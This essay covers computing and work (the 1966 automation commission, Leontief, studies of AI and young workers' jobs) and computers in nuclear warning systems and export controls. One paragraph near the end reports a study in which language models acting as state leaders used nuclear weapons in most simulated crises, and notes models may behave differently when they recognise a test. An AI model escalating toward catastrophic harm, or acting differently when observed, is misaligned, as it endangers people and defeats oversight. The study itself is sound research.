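The Commission blamed the general level of unemployment on demand, but it thought technology was a major factor in the displacement of particular people. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year. The largest displacement was in farming, where output per hour rose by 5.7% a year after the war while output rose by only 1.4%. At those rates, hours of farm work would have roughly halved in the 17 years to 1964. Each farm worker's hours also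 fell by about 11%, so the number of workers would have fallen by about 44%. It actually fell by 42%, from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Many of those who left lacked the education for city jobs and faced racial discrimination, and in the Commission's words "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

The Commission disagreed with the Triple Revolution more about the diagnosis than about the remedies. It wanted the government to employ people who could not find other work in hospitals, schools, parks and similar services, starting with 500,000 jobs at a cost of about $2 billion. It also asked Congress to study a guaranteed minimum income, possibly through a negative income tax, in which the government pays families below a certain income instead of taxing them. Estimates of the cost ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. The 1964 committee had wanted a guaranteed income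 because it thought jobs were disappearing, whereas the Commission wanted one for people who could not work even when jobs were plentiful. President Nixon proposed a limited version in 1969, which passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

At the Commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, assuming 3% unemployment. About 86 million did, and unemployment was 8.5%, after an oil shock and a deep recession. So the employment forecast was fairly accurate, but the Commission had been too optimistic about how well governments could manage demand.

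### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He thought it had left out the most important question, and he used an analogy with horses to explain why. In 1910 some 20 million horses had work in the United States, and for decades they had been eating better and working shorter hours. A commission of experts on horse employment, meeting in 1907, would have forecast plenty of jobs from these trends. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced the horses. Higher spending could not have saved them, because people would have spent the extra money on tractors. Output per remaining horse would have risen sharply, but if horses had demanded more oats in return, farmers would have replaced them sooner.

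Leontief objected that the Commission had assumed that extra spending always creates work for people. If machines can do more and more tasks better and more cheaply than people, the spending goes to whoever owns the machines. He noted that a horse that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered long after other horses lost their jobs. The question then was how to divide the national income between workers and owners, which people in a democracy could settle by voting.

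The comparison with horses is logically sound, but it applies only if machines leave people with nothing they do better. A horse could do little except pull and carry. In 1966 people could do many things that computers could not, including most office work, and Leontief gave no evidence that this was about to change. Whether computers would replace workers as machines had replaced horses depended on which tasks computers could take over, and economists did not study that systematically for another generation.

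### What computers did to work and wages

A payroll program works because somebody was able to write down every step. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) based their explanation of how computers affect jobs on this idea. They called a task routine if a person can do it by following explicit rules, such as adding up wages, filing records or repeating the same movement on an assembly line. Computers replace people in these tasks. In tasks for which nobody can write out the rules, such as managing staff or building a legal case, computers make people more productive by making information easier to get. Some manual work, such as cleaning a hotel room, also can't be reduced to explicit rules, but computers do little to replace or help the people who do it.

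To test this, the three economists matched the Labor Department's ratings of what each occupation required, such as mathematics, planning or finger dexterity, to census and survey data on who held which job from 1960 to 1998, so that they could measure how the mix of tasks changed in each industry. Industries that adopted computers faster shifted more strongly from routine clerical and manual tasks towards analysis and dealing with people. This shift also appeared among workers with the same level of education. The same industries showed little of it in the 1960s, when few firms had computers, which makes it less likely that they were already changing for some other reason.

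They estimated that these shifts could explain about 60% of the growth in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which job counts by occupation would not show. A secretary in 1998, for example, typed less and organised more than one in 1970. The ratings are crude, and industries did not adopt computers at random, so the 60% is best read as a rough estimate.

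Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, studied how automation affected pay. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and country of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over between 1980 and 2016. The estimate is high for groups that earned much of their pay from routine jobs in industries where automation had reduced the labour share, which is the share of income paid as wages. For example, if a group earned 30% of its wages in an industry whose labour share fell by 20%, and its members were twice as likely as the average worker there to hold routine jobs, its loss of tasks from that industry would be 0.3 × 2 × 20% = 12%.

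The groups that lost more tasks had lower wage growth. This accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over the period, and the relationship held when the two economists allowed for weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms. Their measure covers industrial robots and other automatic machinery as well as office computers. It also compares groups with each other, so by itself it can't show whether automation made the average worker richer or poorer.

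The 1960s fear that there would be too few jobs therefore proved wrong, at least for the next sixty years. Wiener's remarks about competing with mechanical slaves and Leontief's about the division of income were closer to the truth. Computers left work for nearly everybody, but people who had earned a decent living by following rules had to accept lower relative wages or learn something else. Some men stopped working altogether. In the mid-1960s about 3% of American men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work, and by the mid-2020s about 11% were, although economists also blame foreign competition, ill health and criminal records for this increase.

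### AI and the jobs of young workers

Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code and images, learns from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. This puts within its reach many tasks that earlier computers could not do, including much of the office work done by college graduates. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure the effect, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and ranked occupations by how far AI could help with or take over their tasks. Software developers and customer service staff are highly exposed by this ranking, unlike home health aides.

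They then tracked employment after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the growth rates for a fixed set of 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million of the workers in the data at the start. They run to April 2026:

| Workers | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |
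| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |

Compounded over those 41 months, the rate in the second row puts exposed young workers about 18% behind their peers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19% in their August 2026 revision, which used data to June. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms had mostly stopped hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay had hardly changed.

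Comparing the published versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* can overstate how fast the effect has grown, because the method changed between them. The original abstract gave a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version gave 16%. By the measure used in 2026, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months. Some evidence suggests it is now growing more slowly. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update, young men's employment grew more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, by 5.2 points a year since ChatGPT's release but by 4.2 points over the latest year. For young women the difference fell from 5.8 points to 1.8, because their employment in the least exposed occupations had started to shrink too.

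In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement*, the three economists list reasons to suspect that AI caused the gap, though they do not claim to have shown it. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and in those that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on skills learned through practice. This looks like the pattern one would expect from a machine that learned mainly from text.

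They also list reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they compare workers with similar education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use.

### Why the studies disagree

Several other studies have found little or no effect. In October 2025, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix of occupations across the American labour market had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab still found no clear link in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used government survey data for June to August 2026,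 when they expected any effect on new graduates to be easiest to see. They found that unemployment among new graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

The small number of young workers in exposed occupations accounts for part of the disagreement. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample. If 38% of them worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations, as workers of all ages did, they were about 2.8% of employees, and a 19% shortfall among them would be about half a percent of all jobs. A study of the whole labour market could easily miss a shortfall that small, so the Yale and payroll results can both be right.

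A fall in employment in an occupation also does not always show up as unemployment. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager is missing from the payroll figures for programmers, but is not unemployed. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job does not count towards any occupation. Fairlie and Wu avoided the second problem by comparing graduates as a group, and they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Their result is therefore the strongest evidence against a large effect on graduates, though it does not rule out that many took worse jobs than they had hoped for.

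The timing of the fall in hiring is a harder problem. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates reduced hiring in many of the same occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI started falling after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT came out. Few firms used ChatGPT even in its first months, so the early part of the fall probably has other explanations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added their fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, when AI is a more believable cause.

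If AI is reducing junior employment, the firms that use it most should show the largest effect, but the evidence on this conflicts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. Neither result is conclusive, because encouragement is a weak measure of use and firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners and is common in the same occupations. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026.

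In the newest study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were not losing jobs any faster but were taking longer to find new ones. The Stanford review had found that unemployment rose less in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.85). It used an exposure score from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the results may differ partly because the studies counted different occupations as exposed.

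Kaymak's finding about job searches agrees with the payroll data, which come from a different source, so slower hiring is the best-supported part of the case that AI is affecting work. Layoff announcements are therefore a poor measure of that effect, since most of the people affected were never hired.

How much of the slower hiring is due to AI is a separate question, similar to the one the Commission faced in 1966. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found larger declines in job-finding among workers in highly exposed occupations. But in *Aggregate or Structural?*, a companion paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, they calculated that less exposed workers account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. They concluded that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one. If weak demand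 explains most of the rest, a stronger economy should bring exposed young workers back into jobs, as the tax cut of 1964 did for people with little schooling. If hiring of these young workers stays low while hiring of everyone else recovers, a weak economy will be a much less plausible explanation.

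## Computers in nuclear warning systems

Air forces put computers into their warning systems because people could not combine the signals from many radars by hand before bombers or missiles arrived. Even with computers, an officer who sees missiles on a screen has only a few minutes to decide whether the attack is real.

### From sensor to leader

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described how a warning reached the American president. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked Hart and Goldwater, both senators, to investigate false alerts. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars later tracked the missile. Computers analysed these signals and sent the results to duty officers at four command posts. The most important were the Pentagon, NORAD (the American and Canadian air defence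 command in Colorado) and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

If the data look suspicious, the officers confer by telephone in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step is a "missile attack conference", which brings in the president and which nobody had called by 1980.

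Most signals went no further than the first step, a display conference. Between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,850 of these, about seven a day, and only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in that period, while the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, lists five in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

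A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and radars detect it roughly halfway. A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives sooner. Bombers need some of the remaining minutes to take off, and launch orders need time to reach missile crews. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Both superpowers therefore automated the work of detecting launches, calculating where the missiles were going and distributing the results, but left the judgement to people.

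### SAGE

The first system to automate these links was built to detect bombers. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and it already had aircraft that could reach the United States across the Arctic. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the physicist George Valley and his committee found that American defences were weakest against low-flying aircraft. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber that flew low for the last tenth of its journey could pass undetected between widely spaced stations. Placing many radars close together would fix this, but someone would have to combine their signals while the aircraft were still moving. Valley wanted a computer to do it, but the manufacturers he called dismissed him as a crackpot. He found a suitable machine, Whirlwind, half-built at his own university, MIT. In September 1950 it displayed a passing aircraft using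 radar signals sent over a telephone line.

The Air Force developed this into the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radar stations turned their echoes into digital code and sent it by telephone to a direction centre, where a computer combined the data into tracks on a screen. Operators selected a track by pointing a light-sensing gun at it, identified the aircraft and assigned fighters to it. The computer calculated the course each fighter should fly. In an early trial, the computer sent its commands straight to a plane's autopilot, and the pilot let the autopilot complete the interception after sighting the target.

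IBM built 24 computers for the direction centres and three similar ones for higher headquarters. Each weighed 250 tons and used 49,000 vacuum tubes, nearly three times as many as ENIAC. Each consisted of two machines, so that one could take over when the other failed, and on average both were down at the same time for less than four hours a year. IBM puts the total cost of SAGE at about $8 billion. *The SAGE Story*, by MITRE, the engineering company that took over the project, notes that this was more than the Manhattan Project cost. By IBM's figures, the computers accounted for about a fifth of SAGE's cost (56 machines at $30 million each), so most of the money presumably went on radars, buildings, telephone lines and software.

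SAGE never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. In trials of a prototype around Boston in 1955 and 1956, 24 of the 62 fighters sent against 50 attacking aircraft made successful interceptions. Success rates in later trials came close to 100%, provided the number of attackers stayed within the system's capacity, which a real attacker would have tried to exceed. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963. Arctic radars could give three to six hours' warning of a bomber, but the most warning anyone could expect of a missile was half an hour.

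### Four false alerts

On 5 October 1960, a missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had detected the rising moon. No part had broken, but the designers had not considered the moon when they specified what the system should do, and the 99.9% presumably covered only the sources of error they had considered. Visitors to NORAD that day reportedly waited in a side office for about twenty minutes to hear whether a war had started. One strong reason to doubt the warning was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

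On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass raid, setting off a six-minute alert. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers called off the alert because the satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles. GAO found that somebody had accidentally fed test scenario data into the computers handling live warnings. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, disputes this. Software for testing the computers had somehow passed its simulated attack to the live displays, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate site for testing.

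At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more eighteen seconds later. About 100 bomber crews started their engines. The screens cleared, then showed missiles from the Soviet Union, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. In Hawaii, the airborne command post for the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Officers doubted that the attack was real because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the screens followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

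The cause was a 46-cent chip in the machine that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, this machine constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD did not use a standard error check, which would probably have caught this. In such a check, the sender adds a number calculated from the rest of the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether it matches. NORAD's staff also could not see the messages they were sending. To find the fault, they left the system running in the same configuration, and on 6 June another false warning sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again.

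During one of these alerts, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, learned in a call at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from waking Carter when he learned in a further call that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of the first call.

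The fourth alert came from a Soviet satellite system, which reported shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command of the warning bunker, reported it as a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he did so because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Many years later he told the BBC that he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, lined up with the satellite's view of an American missile base. The Soviet government published no equivalent of the American reports, so this account depends heavily on what Petrov and other officers said afterwards.

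This was also the most dangerous time of the four. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month, and the United States was about to place new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). These could reach Soviet targets in about twelve minutes.

### Borning's case against launching on warning

A state that launches on warning fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. This policy became more attractive as missiles became more accurate. The American Titan II typically landed within about 1,300 metres of its target, while the newer Minuteman III landed within about 280, close enough to threaten missiles in their concrete silos. Soviet missiles had improved by a similar amount. A government that waited might lose its land-based missiles and its command posts. Neither superpower announced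 that it would launch on warning, but both kept the option open. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, told Congress that US forces were "operationally geared" for it.

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued that no computer system could be reliable enough to justify this. He thought faulty parts were the easier problem, since engineers can add spares and error checks. The harder problem is that designers have to decide in advance what the system should do in every situation, and they cannot foresee them all. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires, but such a proof would not have helped at Thule, where the specification left out the moon.

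Designers usually find their oversights through long use of a system under real conditions. The moon rises every day, so the failure to account for it came to light quickly. But nobody can test a warning system in a real nuclear crisis. The software engineer David Parnas made the same objection to the missile defence that President Reagan proposed in 1983.

A crisis would also change how officers interpreted warnings. They expected the June 1980 alarm to be false, but they might not during a war in Europe, when each side would see the other's bombers starting their engines and respond in kind. Borning's example was the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were actually swans,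 the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on an exercise. An American general reportedly feared that together these reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which then consisted of one massive nuclear strike.

Borning expected that any government adopting the policy would switch it on only in a crisis. The government would then depend most on its computers at a time when it had the least reason to trust them. He thought an isolated computer error was unlikely to start a war, but he worried about one that occurred during a crisis, when both sides were on alert and people were tired.

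The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a safer version of launch on warning. If satellites detected an attack, about fifty missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded signal would arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that random noise would almost never imitate the code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it covered one of the least likely failures. The plan dropped the requirement for radar to confirm what the satellites detected, and Soviet officers watching fifty missiles approach could not have known they were unarmed.

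### Sensors, people and luck

However, all these errors were caught. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people examined the data at every step and only people could order a response. Even Borning agreed that the country had not been close to launching. Hart and Goldwater considered sending crews to the bombers a sensible precaution, since it protected the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter to expect more false alerts but was confident that "human safeguards" would stop them.

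Having two kinds of sensor protects strongly against false alarms. Suppose satellites and radars each give three false alarms a year, at random times, and each alarm lasts five minutes. A radar alarm overlaps with a satellite alarm only if it begins within five minutes of the satellite alarm's start, before or after, a ten-minute window. A year has 525,600 minutes, so overlaps should happen 3 × 3 × 10 ÷ 525,600 = 0.00017 times a year, or about once in 5,800 years.

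That figure holds only if the two alarms are independent. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked properly, but computers further along the chain, where data from both kinds of sensor came together, produced false reports of missiles. Officers could tell the reports were false because they could also check data coming directly from the satellites and some of the radars. If that data had passed through the same faulty computer, the second kind of sensor would have added no protection.

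The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined American nuclear accidents and false warnings, thought the United States had been lucky as well as safe. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, closely connected systems are bound to have accidents. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objected to Brown's confidence because officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of these alerts, or if relations had been worse. Sagan also thought that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician rather than the way they had designed the system.

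The coincidence he described was plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet forces launched four missiles in a submarine exercise. Sensors detected the launch, and for a time one missile looked as if it might be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles at the same time as the false warning.

The checks have sometimes worked in bad conditions too, which is the best answer to Sagan. NORAD dealt with false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Petrov made the right decision in 1983. But Petrov's decision depended partly on his personal distrust of the satellites, and another officer might have trusted them more. Even then, his superiors could have rejected the warning, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is too strong. The checks seem to have worked well in quiet times,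 but there is much less evidence about crises. GAO was less reassured than the senators, and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

### Putting a number on the risk

A rough calculation shows why people can look at the same record and disagree. Suppose there are two serious false alerts a year. This is close to what the United States had between January 1979 and June 1980, when false data led to three or four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months. Suppose also that each alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing every check and causing a launch. Over 40 years there are 80 alerts, so the chance of at least one launch is

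1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸⁰ = 0.077, or about 8%

The first figure has some basis, but the second is a guess, and the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Chance that an alert passes every check | Chance of a launch in 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% |

The absence of any launch so far does little to show which row is right. If each alert had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a launch, there would still be a 45% probability of 80 alerts passing without one. The record makes a chance as high as 1 in 10 very unlikely, but it gives little reason to favor 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 1,000.

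The sum also treats all alerts as equally dangerous, which Borning and Sagan would both dispute. Suppose that 78 of the 80 alerts occur in quiet times and each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, while the other two occur during crises and each have a 1 in 20 chance. The total risk is then about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the two in crises. If that is roughly right, governments would gain more by giving leaders longer to decide in a crisis than by preventing a few more routine alarms. Blair proposed that the United States wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. Submarines at sea could survive that long, but it was doubtful that the communications needed to send them orders could.

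### AI in nuclear command

Governments were automating parts of the launch process long before modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, in case an American strike killed its leaders. If contact with them was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Perimeter may have made it easier for leaders to wait before ordering a launch, since they could expect retaliation even if they died, but it left those officers as the last check on whether the missiles were fired.

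On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment on its own in 2022, and in December 2024 Congress wrote a similar principle into law. The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

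The commitment to human control is worth having, but it would have changed nothing in the four false alerts, because humans controlled the decision in all of them. The errors came earlier, in detecting and reporting attacks, which is where armed forces most want to use AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should help leaders by analysing information faster but should never make the decision for them. Borning warned in 1987 about computers that merge many sources into one picture, because people have less time to check the result as the amount of data grows. An officer who sees only the merged picture also loses the direct view of the sensors that showed the 1979 and 1980 alerts were false.

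Borning also doubted that the military AI of his time, which followed rules written by experts, would be useful in situations the experts had not foreseen. Newer systems learn from examples instead, but there are none of a real nuclear attack, so developers have to use simulated ones. These systems could therefore also fail in situations their developers did not foresee, as the radar at Thule did.

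*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested three leading language models as the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. A model that can identify a crisis as a game may behave differently in a real one, and no government is known to be planning to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The result matters more for AI as an adviser, since a leader with a few minutes to decide may have no time to get a second opinion.

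## Computing power in the rivalry between states

Governments wanted computers to design weapons as well as to detect them. In December 1945, before the Army announced ENIAC, physicists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory began using it to find out whether Edward Teller's design for a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", would keep burning once it ignited. *From Mars to Minerva*, a history of computing in the American atomic laboratories, describes how the laboratories went on to develop computers themselves.

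ENIAC's fast memory held only twenty numbers, so the physicists had to leave out much of the physics. The results looked encouraging, but fuller calculations in 1950, first by hand and then on ENIAC, showed that the Super would fizzle. Los Alamos built its own stored-program computer, MANIAC, whose first job was also work on the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum.

### Why weapons work needs so much calculation

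Designers cannot watch the inside of an exploding bomb, so they model it as a grid of small cells and calculate how heat and pressure pass from each cell to its neighbours, one time step after another. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. Designers must also halve the time step, because otherwise a pressure wave could cross a whole cell in one step. The work rises 8 × 2 = 16 times, so a computer that is twice as fast makes the simulation only about 19% finer. The same arithmetic applies to simulations of the air around a missile or a fighter.

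Each binary digit added to a code's key doubles the work of breaking the code by trying every key. DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, had keys of 56 binary digits, which allowed about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. A machine would have to test about 830 billion keys a second to try them all in a day. Missiles also needed small onboard computers to steer them. In the early 1960s, the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft took most of the chips that American factories made.

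### CoCom

An export control lets a government deny such machines to a rival. Officials list the products they want to restrict, usually by a technical measure such as speed. A seller must then apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the purpose, and officials can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the US Commerce Department, reports that supercomputer buyers sometimes had to accept 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded the machine's activity, and limits on who could use it. Officials wanted these conditions because a buyer could also use a weather-forecasting computer to design a warhead.

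An export control fails if the buyer can get the same technology from another country. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening Soviet bloc forces. Its members had no treaty, but they agreed on common lists of restricted goods and enforced them through their own laws. How strictly they did so depended on politics. In the mid-1970s the American firm Control Data sold large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Presidents Carter and Reagan tightened the rules and cancelled sales.

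Smugglers got some machines through, though in 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer on their way to the Soviet Union. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a Soviet bloc country secretly obtained a supercomputer, and they judged the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations". The small number of known cases is imperfect evidence, since successful smuggling may go undetected. Soviet hardware is better evidence for their judgement. The fastest Soviet machine to reach series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, did 94 million calculations a second, while the American Cray-1 had been capable of 160 million in 1976.

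The controls also cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites this figure in arguing that the controls damaged the industry they depended on.

### France and the Plan Calcul

The United States also restricted computer exports to an ally, France. France had tested an atomic bomb in 1960, and President de Gaulle wanted a hydrogen bomb. President Johnson's administration opposed independent nuclear forces and in the mid-1960s refused to let the French Atomic Energy Commission buy the largest American computers, including Control Data's 6600, then the fastest in the world. It later allowed some sales in return for a promise that France would not use the machines for weapons.

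The refusal came soon after the American company General Electric took control of Bull, the main French computer maker. In 1966 de Gaulle's government responded to both with the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. It merged several firms to form CII and founded the research institute now called Inria. CII's first large machines used a design licensed from an American company. CII never became a serious rival to IBM, and in the mid-1970s the government merged it into a partly American group.

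France first tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The refusal probably delayed it a little, but French participants mostly blamed their failure until 1967 to work out how to use an atomic explosion to compress the hydrogen fuel. China tested its hydrogen bomb in June 1967 with much weaker computers, less than three years after its first atomic test. American officials therefore seem to have overestimated how much a first hydrogen bomb depended on a fast computer. Computers mattered more for later work, such as making warheads smaller with fewer tests.

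### The Soviet copy of System/360

Soviet engineers could design good computers. Their BESM-6 of the late 1960s did about a million operations a second. But the Soviet Union built several families of computers that could not run one another's programs, so its few programmers kept rewriting the same software for different machines.

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that all ran the same programs. In December 1967 the Soviet government decided to copy it, and its East European allies joined the project. Engineers worked from IBM's published manuals and from machines they managed to obtain. By reproducing the processor's instruction set, they could run software that had taken IBM and its customers thousands of person-years to write.

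Copying also meant a delay, because the first copies came into use in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the successor, System/370. Sergei Lebedev, who had led the design of the BESM-6, opposed the plan. It is hard to say whether Soviet designs would have done better, because Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives for any computer. CoCom had more effect on these parts than on the design, which anybody could read about. This fits a pattern in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), which compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found that governments have much more trouble controlling non-physical things than physical ones.

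### When a performance threshold can work

By the 1980s, factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and officials could no longer control the export of every machine. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on some personal computers for the first time. It kept strict rules only for machines above a performance threshold, which it then had to keep raising. Companies complained that it raised the threshold too slowly. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, whose workstations were used to make the effects for *Jurassic Park*, challenged President Clinton over export limits that the company's workstations now exceeded.

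Goodman and colleagues worked out where a threshold should go. They argued that the policy makes sense only if three things are true: important military problems need fast computers, hostile countries have the skills to use them, and sellers can keep the machines from those countries. This gives a simple test. A threshold must be higher than the performance that any determined buyer can get anyway, and lower than the performance that important military work requires:

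uncontrollable performance < threshold < military need

A machine is hard to control if it is small, sold by the thousand through independent dealers, and upgradable by the buyer. By 1995 a customer could buy a modest workstation with a few processors and add more later. The lower limit for controls also depends on the best machine that a hostile country can build for itself.

The military need for computing power is the minimum performance at which a computer is useful for a given job. A codebreaker who needs the answer within a day gains little from a computer that takes a month. The Stanford researchers found these minimums by asking the people who did the work, and measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Weapons research formed one cluster starting at about 7,000 Mtops, and military operations, such as defending ships against missiles, formed another at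 about 10,000.

| Date | Performance nobody could control (Mtops) | Thresholds that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | 5,000 to 7,000, protecting both clusters |
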